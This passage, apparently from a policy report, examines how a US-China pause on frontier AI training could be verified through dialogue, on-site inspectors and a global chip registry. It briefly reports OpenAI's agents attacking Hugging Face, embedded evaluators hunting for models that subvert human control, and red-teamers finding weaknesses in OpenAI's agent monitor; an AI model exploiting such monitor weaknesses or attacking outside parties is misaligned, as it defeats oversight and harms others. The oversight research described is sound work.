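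The comparison is imperfect because missiles are easy to count, whereas there is no agreed measure of how fast AI is improving itself. Even METR, which had Anthropic's cooperation, could only place the company's speed-up within a wide range. An American inspector in a Chinese laboratory would presumably get less help. A full pause is politically harder for governments, but it may be easier to verify, just as a complete ban on a missile is easier to check than a cap.

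The ladder could also save time, because agreements on the easier steps would give the two sides practice in working together and some reason to trust each other. But if they negotiated the steps one after another and each took even two years, the pause would come after eight years. With a short deadline, the easier steps help only if the two sides negotiate the harder ones at the same time.

Others in the industry want less than Amodei's top step. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supports "pacing" but says this does not mean stopping and that progress will stay rapid. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that a few powerful laboratories in one country would end up writing the rules. The Chinese government could easily make the same complaint. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Associated Press that the necessary cooperation between governments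 and companies is "highly unrealistic" at present.

### What the two governments have agreed so far

American and Chinese officials talked about AI more in 2026 than in any earlier year, but they have not publicly discussed limits on training. The current round began in May, when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. In 2024, Xi and Joe Biden had reached an understanding that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons.

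The two sides took four months to hold a first meeting. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), they met in September as part of their eighth round of trade talks. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade negotiations, also lead the AI dialogue. This gives the dialogue senior backing but also means a trade dispute could derail it.

At a summit in Washington later that month, the leaders announced a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The White House text refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese text to an "AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the White House title does not mean that the talks are about superintelligence in the usual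 sense. In both texts, the governments promise only to "exchange views on risks and benefits".

Even the warning channel needs much more work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US-funded broadcaster Voice of America that both governments would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on which incidents to pass on, and find technical staff to run the channel (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). In the same report, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries currently allow. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept a freeze while it is behind.

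In November Bessent went slightly further, saying in a speech that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). That is a modest start on Amodei's second step. To complete that step, Gilad Abiri proposes in the Caixin opinion piece *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

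Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). According to the Chinese account of the meeting, the two countries would also cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

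Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Governments can quickly make an unwritten promise with no checks, so this one is poor evidence of how quickly they could agree on inspections.

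The officials scheduled their second AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*). Neither side appears to have published a result by early December.

In July, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) argued that the major powers were beginning to agree on AI's most catastrophic risks even as they competed over almost everything else. That makes Amodei's first step look achievable, because the governments can agree that terrorists should not have AI-designed pathogens without giving up any of their own research.

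Neither government has offered to slow AI development. In Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good" and said the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" it, although he added that it needed watching. Beijing talks more readily about governance and safety, but it pairs them with development and has proposed no limit on its own companies. A few American politicians want a pause. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, called for one in November and said it could not wait until 2027.

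By Guest's definition, the risk awareness moment has probably not happened among the people who would have to negotiate, so the four years have probably not started. Leaders in both countries now mention AI risk regularly, but they still won't consider extreme measures. Attitudes could change quickly after a serious accident, as they did after the Cuban missile crisis, though nobody can control when one happens.

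The wider relationship is also getting worse over chips, the area that matters most for a pause. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, a measure aimed at Chinese companies that rent computing power in other countries. Beijing called it "economic coercion". Two weeks later American agencies warned companies about growing risks in China, and the Chinese commerce ministry accused the agencies of "smearing" the country (WPXI, *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*). The trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

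The two presidents are due to meet for a fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). If they unexpectedly opened serious talks on a pause there, Guest's estimate would imply a signing at the end of 2030.

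## How quickly could inspectors be in place?

The first inspectors could probably enter data centres within about six months of an agreement, or within weeks if governments had trained them beforehand. Covering every declared site would probably take one to three years. These are rough estimates based on past inspectorates, and they count only from the date both governments grant a right of entry.

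### What an inspector would do

The first job is to count AI data centres and the chips in them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that each country declare both, and that inspectors then visit and check a random sample.

Sampling works well against large-scale cheating. If a site declares *N* chips, *m* of them are missing and inspectors check *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is roughly

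*1 − (1 − n / N)^m*

Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. Inspectors who check 300 at random have a 95% chance of discovering that chips are missing. If only 16 are missing, the most the MIRI draft lets anyone hold unregistered, inspectors would have to check about 17,000 for the same chance. But an owner who took 16 chips from each of fifty such sites would have a 91% chance of being caught if inspectors checked 300 at every site.

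Inspectors also have to check that the chips are what the owner says they are. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests comparing each chip's unique identifier with the declared inventory and looking for signs of tampering. It cites the seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts on nuclear material. Each seal has its own number and shows visible damage if anyone opens it. Cameras and guarded exits would help stop owners from moving chips out between visits.

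Confirming that hardware is off is simpler, because a chip without electricity cannot compute. Inspectors could disconnect the power, seal the switches and check for backup generators. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them at full power need about 70 megawatts for the chips alone. A meter on the supply line would make that much power use very hard to hide.

Surprise visits are meant to catch what routine visits miss, but governments may hesitate to ask for them. Members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can request challenge inspections at short notice, but none did in its first 25 years, probably because accusing another member is politically risky and embarrassing if the inspectors find nothing. The United States and China might be just as reluctant to accuse each other, even under a treaty that gave neither a veto.

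### Does the work need only access?

Scher and Thiergart write that physical inspections "could be implemented immediately" if inspectors can get into the buildings. MIRI's *Summary* of their report, published in March 2026, says "almost immediately" and adds that inspections would require a tighter and more detailed agreement than remote methods.

The technology for finding out where chips are and keeping them there already exists. Inspectors could use cameras, seals and serial numbers, and nuclear inspectors have used similar tools for decades. But Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the verification methods they review, including most ways to check what chips are doing, need years of research before they can be used.

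Arranging access would also require the two sides to agree on how much notice inspectors give, which rooms they enter, what they may photograph and whose equipment they use. Equipment could be particularly contentious, since a camera near another country's most valuable servers is an obvious place to hide a listening device. The host would want to take the inspectors' camera apart first, and the inspectors would not trust one that the host supplied.

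Inspectors can start work before all their equipment is ready, as they did under the INF Treaty. American inspectors arrived at the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk in July 1988, but the X-ray machine they were supposed to use on large containers was not in use until early 1990, after arguments about how to operate it. In the meantime they measured containers and looked inside a few. Inspectors at data centres could likewise start by counting chips by hand and install better equipment later.

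*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a slower route than MIRI. Trial inspections of data centres would begin only in the fifth phase, after countries have got used to sharing information, and would cover only the largest clusters. That order makes sense if governments have many years. With a short deadline, trial inspections should come first, because they would show early which rules the two sides cannot agree on.

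### How long past inspectorates took

In the table, the legal start is the date when a treaty, resolution or government order created the inspectorate or gave it its powers.

| Inspectorate | Legal start | First inspection | Wait | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA (nuclear material) | July 1957 | 1962 | About 5 years | Roughly 200 inspectors by the mid-1980s, under 300 in recent years |
| On-Site Inspection Agency (US agency for the INF Treaty) | January 1988 | July 1988 | 5–6 months | Up to 200 inspectors for visits and 200 for the factory |
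| UN and IAEA inspectors in Iraq | April 1991 | May 1991 | 6 weeks | Small teams, many on loan from governments |
| Test-ban treaty organisation (CTBTO) | November 1996 | None | 30 years so far | About 300 staff, no standing inspectors |
| OPCW (chemical weapons) | April 1997 | June 1997 | 1–2 months | About 200 inspectors by around 2000 |

The On-Site Inspection Agency is the closest model for an AI pause, because it served a treaty between two rivals who inspected each other. The US government set it up within weeks of signing the treaty and used the months before ratification to recruit. The agency could borrow missile specialists and Russian speakers from the armed forces. When inspections began, its teams visited more than 100 Soviet sites in two months. The treaty also gave them a big advantage by including a detailed list of sites and missiles.

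The OPCW's first inspection came more than four years after a preparatory commission began hiring, training and writing manuals in early 1993. Leaving out that preparation makes the OPCW look faster than it was. American chemical companies did not receive their first inspectors until May 2000, because Congress did not pass the necessary law until late 1998 and officials needed another year to write the regulations. An AI agreement could easily run into the same problem, since most large American data centres belong to private companies.

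The IAEA's slow start had more to do with politics than with technical difficulty. The Soviet Union and India opposed its inspections in the early years, and there were few reactors to inspect. The agency did not move much faster after the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it a far larger job in March 1970. The first inspection agreement under that treaty, with Finland, took effect almost two years later.

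Although the nuclear test ban treaty is not yet in force, the CTBTO has built most of a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which has detected every North Korean nuclear test. It has also rehearsed inspections, including a large exercise in Jordan in 2014. But it has no right to carry out a real inspection until the treaty enters into force. Governments that train inspectors for an AI pause early may likewise have to wait a long time to use them.

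Iraq is the best evidence that inspectors trained in advance can start work quickly. The UN created a new inspectorate in December 1999, and it trained staff for almost three years while Iraq refused to let them in. After the Security Council gave Iraq a final warning in November 2002, inspectors were at work within three weeks. But Iraq had lost one war and was facing another, and nobody could put the United States or China under that kind of pressure.

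### How many inspectors a pause would need

How quickly inspectors could be in place depends mostly on whether they are based at the sites or visit them. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees, allowing for shifts, holidays and illness. Two people on duty at each of 100 large data centres would therefore take about 1,000 inspectors, more than three times as many as the IAEA has worldwide.

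Periodic visits require far fewer inspectors. If a team of ten can inspect one site a week, 20 teams could visit 1,000 sites a year. That would take 200 inspectors, about as many as the OPCW had within three years. But operators who expect one visit a year have plenty of time to cheat, so this only works if cameras and seals are used to monitor sites between visits.

Recruiting inspectors may be harder than paying them. The technicians who know data centres best work for the companies under inspection or their suppliers, so they would have conflicts of interest. Each government would also want to check inspectors' backgrounds before sending them to a rival's facilities or admitting the rival's inspectors to its own. But ordinary technicians can learn to count and seal chips in weeks, so a small group of experts could lead teams of them.

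### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These commitments, now a few weeks old, are the nearest thing AI has to resident inspectors.

Anthropic took about a month to put outside evaluators in place. On 15 October 2026, its *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the team has six people, with company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR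 may publicly question. Other evaluators have less freedom; SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, for example, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI took about two months and offered less than it had promised. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. In the largest commitment described so far, six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert human control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

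The restrictions mainly limit whom the assessors may talk to and what they may repeat. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, it must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but says it does not meet Altman's commitment.

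These arrangements tell us more about access than about inspection, since the evaluators study models and safeguards and do not count chips. They show that a willing company can admit a small team within weeks, but also that it will bargain over staff interviews and publication even with evaluators it chose and invited. A government admitting a rival's inspectors will presumably bargain much harder.

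The time that evaluators get on site matters too. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. With more time, even two people can find problems. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, discovered several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents by attacking it for three weeks.

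Public authorities have moved more slowly than the companies. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but the European Commission could not use its power to evaluate general-purpose models until August 2026. That power lets the Commission demand access to a model, including its source code. In July 2026, Illinois adopted a law that requires independent audits of leading AI developers starting in 2028, at least 17 months later. Legislators chose these delays partly to give companies time to prepare, so an emergency law could be faster. But even the Illinois delay is longer than the time some forecasters expect before AI can take over AI research.

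### What inspectors would not see

Like a satellite, an inspector inside the building cannot tell whether a chip is doing training or inference, because a running chip looks the same in both cases. The inspector also cannot see how large the model is or how much compute has already gone into it.

Accurate records of chip activity would help inspectors. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need chips that keep activity logs to detect banned training, and they list doctored logs as a way to evade inspection. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* is more optimistic, and includes the split of compute between training and inference among the things outsiders can verify today or soon. But it warns that human audits need some access and trust, and that existing techniques cannot reliably verify a model's inner workings. Between rivals, then, early inspections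 could show that chips are present or switched off, but not that running chips are being used within the rules.

Some sites would probably stay closed. The board notes that even basic facts such as a data centre's location or capacity can reveal strategic secrets. Military and intelligence computers are the obvious candidates for exemption, which has plenty of precedent. The recognised nuclear powers choose which of their facilities the IAEA may inspect. The American law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. When the IAEA asked to see two suspicious sites in North Korea in 1993, the government called them military and announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

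Companies also have secrets to protect. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that in the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets, and the treaty still has no inspectorate.

A single exemption from inspection could defeat a pause. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that the United States uses to simulate nuclear weapons, has more than 43,000 processors, each roughly as fast as an H100. At half its peak speed, it could perform 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit for a training run, in about 13 hours. The United States is very unlikely to let Chinese inspectors inside, and China presumably has computers that it would guard just as closely.

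At Votkinsk the two sides got around this problem by keeping the inspectors outside the factory, where they checked what came out of the gate. Inspectors could similarly stay outside a secret data centre and count the chips going in. But a trained model would be harder to catch at the gate than a missile, which has to leave by road or rail, because the model can be carried out on a pocket-sized disk or never leave the building.

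## How long would it take to register and track the world's AI chips?

Inspectors need a list of places to visit, and nobody has a complete one. Governments with emergency powers could probably list about three-quarters of the world's AI chips within nine months, and 90% about a year later. Ordinary legislation would add at least a year. These estimates count all the chips that owners declare, even if nobody has checked the declarations.

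Tracking new chips from the factory is easier than finding those that companies already own, and it could start sooner, but enforcing a pause requires both.

### Finding the chips already sold

The best public count comes from the research group Epoch AI. Koopmanschap and Barten report it as 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million (78%) to their owners but identified the buildings that house only about 3 million (15%).

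The 15% figure understates how many chips a government could locate, because Epoch relied on public sources such as building permits, company documents and satellite images, and looked only for large facilities. If all the chips it located are among those it traced to an owner, about 12.7 million more have a known owner but no public address. Those owners know where their chips are, so a government that made them list their sites would get most of the missing addresses at once.

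The remaining 4.5 million chips are harder to register and track. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million to China and the other 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Somewhere between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

The more widely owners have spread these chips, the harder they would be to find. Investigators would have to find 336 sites if the 3.36 million chips were in clusters of 10,000, but 210,000 sites if they were in clusters of 16.

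Satellites help find only large data centres. The main feature that distinguishes a data centre from a warehouse in a satellite image is its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten put the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect at about 10 megawatts, enough to run and cool roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. At the same power per chip, a cluster of 16 chips needs about 16 kilowatts, roughly what two or three home chargers for electric cars use.

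For smaller sites, investigators would have to rely on records. Sales records are the best place to start, because almost every AI chip comes from one of a few designers. Investigators could ask Nvidia which server makers received its chips, then ask those companies who bought the servers, and so on until they reached the final owner. In a recent case, Bloomberg found servers with Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre. The server maker Gigabyte then confirmed that it had originally shipped them to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Gigabyte's records identified the first buyer but did not show the later move to Shanghai.

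Tax offices could check the registry against company tax records, because a company that deducts the cost of its servers over several years has to list them as assets. That would catch companies that forgot to register or hoped nobody would notice. It would work less well against a shell company that never intended to file honest accounts.

Electricity companies already meter their large customers, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates power monitoring as ready to use for rough detection. Power records would give investigators a list of buildings worth visiting, but electricity use alone can't distinguish AI training from other computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari also found no published study of how often the method raises false alarms.

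Cloud providers have better data about their own machines because their billing records already show which chips each customer uses and for how long. Ansari considers these records usable now, though they omit chips that companies run on their own premises.

### Following new chips from the factory

New chips pass through so few factories that tracking them would take roughly four steps:

1. TSMC fabricates the processor and tests it. The registry opens an entry for each working chip.
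2. A packaging plant joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. TSMC dominates this step too, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative of comparable scale or quality.
3. An assembler builds the chips into servers and records which chips went into which machine.
4. The servers go to a declared data centre, where someone checks the serial numbers on arrival.

Memory provides an independent count of AI chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all of the memory, and each H100 uses five working stacks, so five million stacks should yield one million H100s. A large shortfall would mean that someone had diverted memory or failed to report chips. ASML's engineers help maintain the lithography machines it sells, so the company has a good idea of where advanced chips can be made. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today and will probably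 remain so in the coming years.

Manufacturers already track their products for quality control and billing, so a first version of the registry mainly needs them to share that data. An order from the governments of Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands would cover all the companies named above. If those governments agreed, tracking could probably start within a few months.

A global registry needs Beijing's cooperation because Chinese factories also make AI chips, though in smaller numbers and with older equipment. Registrars would also have to check buyers' identities as well as count the chips, because a factory can be wrong about its customer. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the world's most important chipmaker, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

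Inspectors at the factory would also miss any smuggling that happens later in the supply chain. Servers may go through assemblers, distributors and cloud companies in several countries before anyone switches them on. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that smuggled chips leak out "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

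### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Location verification could cover part of the journey after the factory. The usual method times how long a chip takes to answer a message. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the idea, which depends on trusted "landmark servers" at known locations:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret digital key that identifies it.
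2. A landmark server sends the chip a message that nobody could have predicted.
3. The chip signs the message with its key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip answered.
5. The server uses the delay to calculate how far away the chip could be.

The last step relies on the speed of light, which is about 300 kilometres per millisecond. The message has to travel both ways, so a chip that answers after *t* milliseconds is at most

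*d = 150 × t*

kilometres away. Suppose a chip is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur and a server in Singapore gets its answer in 8 milliseconds. The chip must be within 1,200 kilometres of Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so an answer from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

A quick answer therefore proves that the chip isn't in China, but not that it's in Malaysia, because Jakarta and Ho Chi Minh City are also within 1,200 kilometres. Servers in several places can narrow the area, but ordinary network delays make the result imprecise. A slow answer proves very little, since the chip might be far away or the connection might be bad.

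This is good enough for export controls, which mostly depend on which country a chip is in. Enforcing a pause would require knowing which building it is in, so that inspectors could visit. Remote checks could detect that chips had moved a long way, but somebody would still have to confirm the address.

Some existing chips can do this with new software. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s, and CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026) reports that every Nvidia data-centre processor has a built-in digital certificate. Older chips and those from other companies may lack a suitable key. An update to a chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, could also make the chip stop working unless its owner regularly renewed a licence. But the owner would have to install the update, and someone hiding a chip has no reason to do so.

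Stronger protection would require new hardware, such as a sealed security unit on the chip that stops working if somebody tampers with it. Ansari cites an estimate that the most demanding functions of this kind, like a built-in meter for computing work, would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely, or five and a half to eight years in total. A pause that had to begin before 2030 could not rely on these functions.

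Remote checks also fail whenever a chip has no power. An unplugged chip isn't training anything, but the registry can't show whether it is in a warehouse or on its way to another country. At the Senate hearing, Huang said servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone sets them up (AP's *Jensen Huang concedes that Nvidia chips have been smuggled*).

Location checks would also lead to the same dispute over equipment that inspectors' cameras would. Nvidia puts the keys into its chips, and American companies or agencies would probably run many of the landmark servers, so China would presumably want its own servers. Chinese chips would need an equivalent system that the United States trusted.

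### Nvidia's own tracking

Nvidia already has software that does some of this. Fleet Intelligence, introduced in 2025, collects readings such as power use, temperature and network delay, and signs them with the chip's certificate. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use it.

The tool covers just over 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of Epoch's count, after roughly a year of almost entirely voluntary use. The new requirement should raise the number quickly, because customers only have to install free software. One American reseller with customers in Malaysia said it would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval for chips (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

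Fleet Intelligence is still far from being a government registry. Nvidia says the tool lets customers verify where their chips are for US government audits, so the customer remains closely involved. In early November, when Nvidia had applied a narrower version of the rule to partners in South-East Asia, *Nvidia закручивает гайки* (2026) reported that the software did not automatically send locations to Nvidia. The rule also does not cover the large American cloud companies, which probably own most of the chips Epoch traced.

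Nvidia will keep sending people to check chips at customers' sites because it can learn little from software about servers that are still in boxes.

### What the smuggling cases reveal

In 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". At the December hearing he conceded that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia's chips into China, but said the company had never knowingly allowed it.

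Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that smugglers typically use a shell company or distributor in a third country to import AI chips lawfully, relabel them and send them on to China. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 at a time. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme worth about $2.5 billion.

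The largest allegation concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. The Wall Street Journal reported that Megaspeed had helped move about $12 billion worth of Nvidia processors to China between March 2024 and June 2025, according to Excélsior's *Nvidia vigilará sus chips en el extranjero para evitar contrabando hacia China*. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof of this but was still investigating. The Justice Department is also investigating.

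An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, so $12 billion would buy roughly 380,000 of them. That is about 2% of the world's stock of AI chips, but it could fill three very large data centres. So a registry that covered 98% of all chips could still miss enough to break a pause, if one owner brought the missing chips together.

The Megaspeed case also shows how long it can take to investigate one customer. Huang said he learned of a federal investigation "sometime in 2024", according to the L.A. Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026). Nvidia tried to inspect shipments, but Megaspeed blocked some of the checks. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in the summer of 2025. The Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign companies, until 23 November 2026. By then the investigation had lasted at least 22 months, and the public still does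 not know where all the chips went.

Importing countries often know no more than Nvidia does. Malaysia's trade minister has urged the company to disclose which businesses buy its chips there, which suggests his government lacks a full list. A registry that collected customs and sales data from both ends of each shipment would have made the Malaysian stage of this trade much easier to see.

### The law in December 2026

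The main American proposal for tracking chips is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. It would require advanced chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export and require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion. CSIS notes that these mechanisms could include software that periodically confirms a chip's location with a server.

The Senate version has short deadlines, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. Location verification would become a condition of export within 180 days. The government would study further protections within a year and could require them within two years after that. If the president signed the bill at the end of 2026, location checks would begin by about the end of June 2027 and any further protections by the end of 2029.

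The House version may be weaker. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that, according to the House committee on China, the bill requires location verification. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) says the bill does not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, and counts existing security practices as compliance. Both accounts could be right if site visits and paperwork are enough to verify a location. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the reporting rules.

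Neither version is law yet. The Senate has added the act to its annual defence bill, along with two other bills on chip exports (The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026)). The scandal over Huang's affair with a former Megaspeed executive, whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence, has increased support. Huang does not believe she was a spy, and Beijing calls the allegations unfounded. The House's Republican speaker and Democratic leader both want chip restrictions in the final defence bill, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

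Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, puts the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures will pass at up to 65% (Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026)). He supports tighter rules, so his estimate may be too high.

Part of the delay has come from the chip industry. Trade associations say the law should not require location checks until they have been validated "at a global deployment scale". The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that nobody can validate them at that scale without deploying them. It adds that chips already report their temperature and power use, so adding location needs little technical change. The industry's concern is fair, since a method tested on a few chips may produce many false alarms across millions, but a phased rollout that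 began with warnings rather than penalties would address most of it.

In May the Senate also passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information. The Commerce Department would have 120 days to open a secure website for their reports, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill then went to the House. The office of its sponsor, Senator Mike Rounds, cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks, each with transactions worth more than $100 million.

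Existing export rules create partial records. The Commerce Department's November rule on remote access also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Licence files that a House committee released in November show that by May the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. None of those chips had shipped by then, so the files show who had permission to buy chips, but not where any chips are.

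These measures all concern exports, so none would register the chips that stay in the United States. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 went further, giving the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports on computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s. That threshold is more than 6,000 times the cluster size at which the MIRI draft requires registration. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari takes the order as evidence that governments can administer such a reporting requirement, but nobody tested whether companies would report honestly.

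### How fast a registry could fill

As before, the law and the database can be prepared at the same time, and the filing period starts once both are ready. Biden's order suggests that the law would take three months under emergency powers. Congress would allow four months for a whistleblower website, so six months is a reasonable guess for a secure chip database. If owners then get three months to file, the first full set of declarations arrives after nine months.

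Under ordinary legislation, *a* is much longer. The Chip Security Act was introduced 19 months ago and still isn't law. At that pace, the first declarations would take at least 22 months.

Suppose that the first filings cover the 78% of chips whose owners Epoch has traced, and that the registry records every new chip from then on. The share it covers after *t* years is

*C = 1 − (1 − d) × ((1 − r) / g)^t*

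Here *d* is the share of existing chips that owners declare at the start, *r* is the share of old chips that owners retire each year, and *g* is the factor by which the total number of chips grows each year. The table uses illustrative rates, not measured ones. Owners retire 10% of old chips a year, and the total either grows by 50% or doubles each year.

| Years after the first filings | New chips only, 50% growth | New chips only, doubling | With traced owners' chips, 50% growth | With traced owners' chips, doubling |
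|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 78% | 78% |
| 1 | 40% | 55% | 87% | 90% |
| 2 | 64% | 80% | 92% | 95% |
| 3 | 78% | 91% | 95% | 98% |

With the traced owners' chips included, coverage reaches 90% about 12 months after the first filings if the stock doubles every year, and about 19 months after if it grows by 50% a year. A decision in December 2026 would bring the first filings in September 2027 and 90% coverage between September 2028 and April 2029. Kokotajlo's median forecast in April for an automated coder was mid-2028, which is before either coverage date.

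Coverage rises faster when measured by computing power rather than number of chips, because new chips are usually faster than old ones. In the first column, for every 100 chips at the start, 90 remain after one year and 60 new ones have been added, so the registry covers 40% of all chips. If each new chip is twice as fast as an old one, the registry covers 57% of the computing power.

The percentages are more reassuring than they should be, though. They rise mostly because the total grows, not because anyone finds the missing chips. A pause depends far more on how many untraced chips are still running than on the percentage. Of the 4.5 million that Epoch could not trace to a company, about 3.3 million would still be running after three years.

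Growth in the number of chips might also slow once a pause begins, because companies that can't train larger models may buy fewer. If the total stopped growing and owners only replaced old chips, coverage would take more than seven years to rise from 78% to 90%. Governments would therefore have to persuade or force the remaining owners to declare their untraced chips, rather than wait for those chips to wear out.

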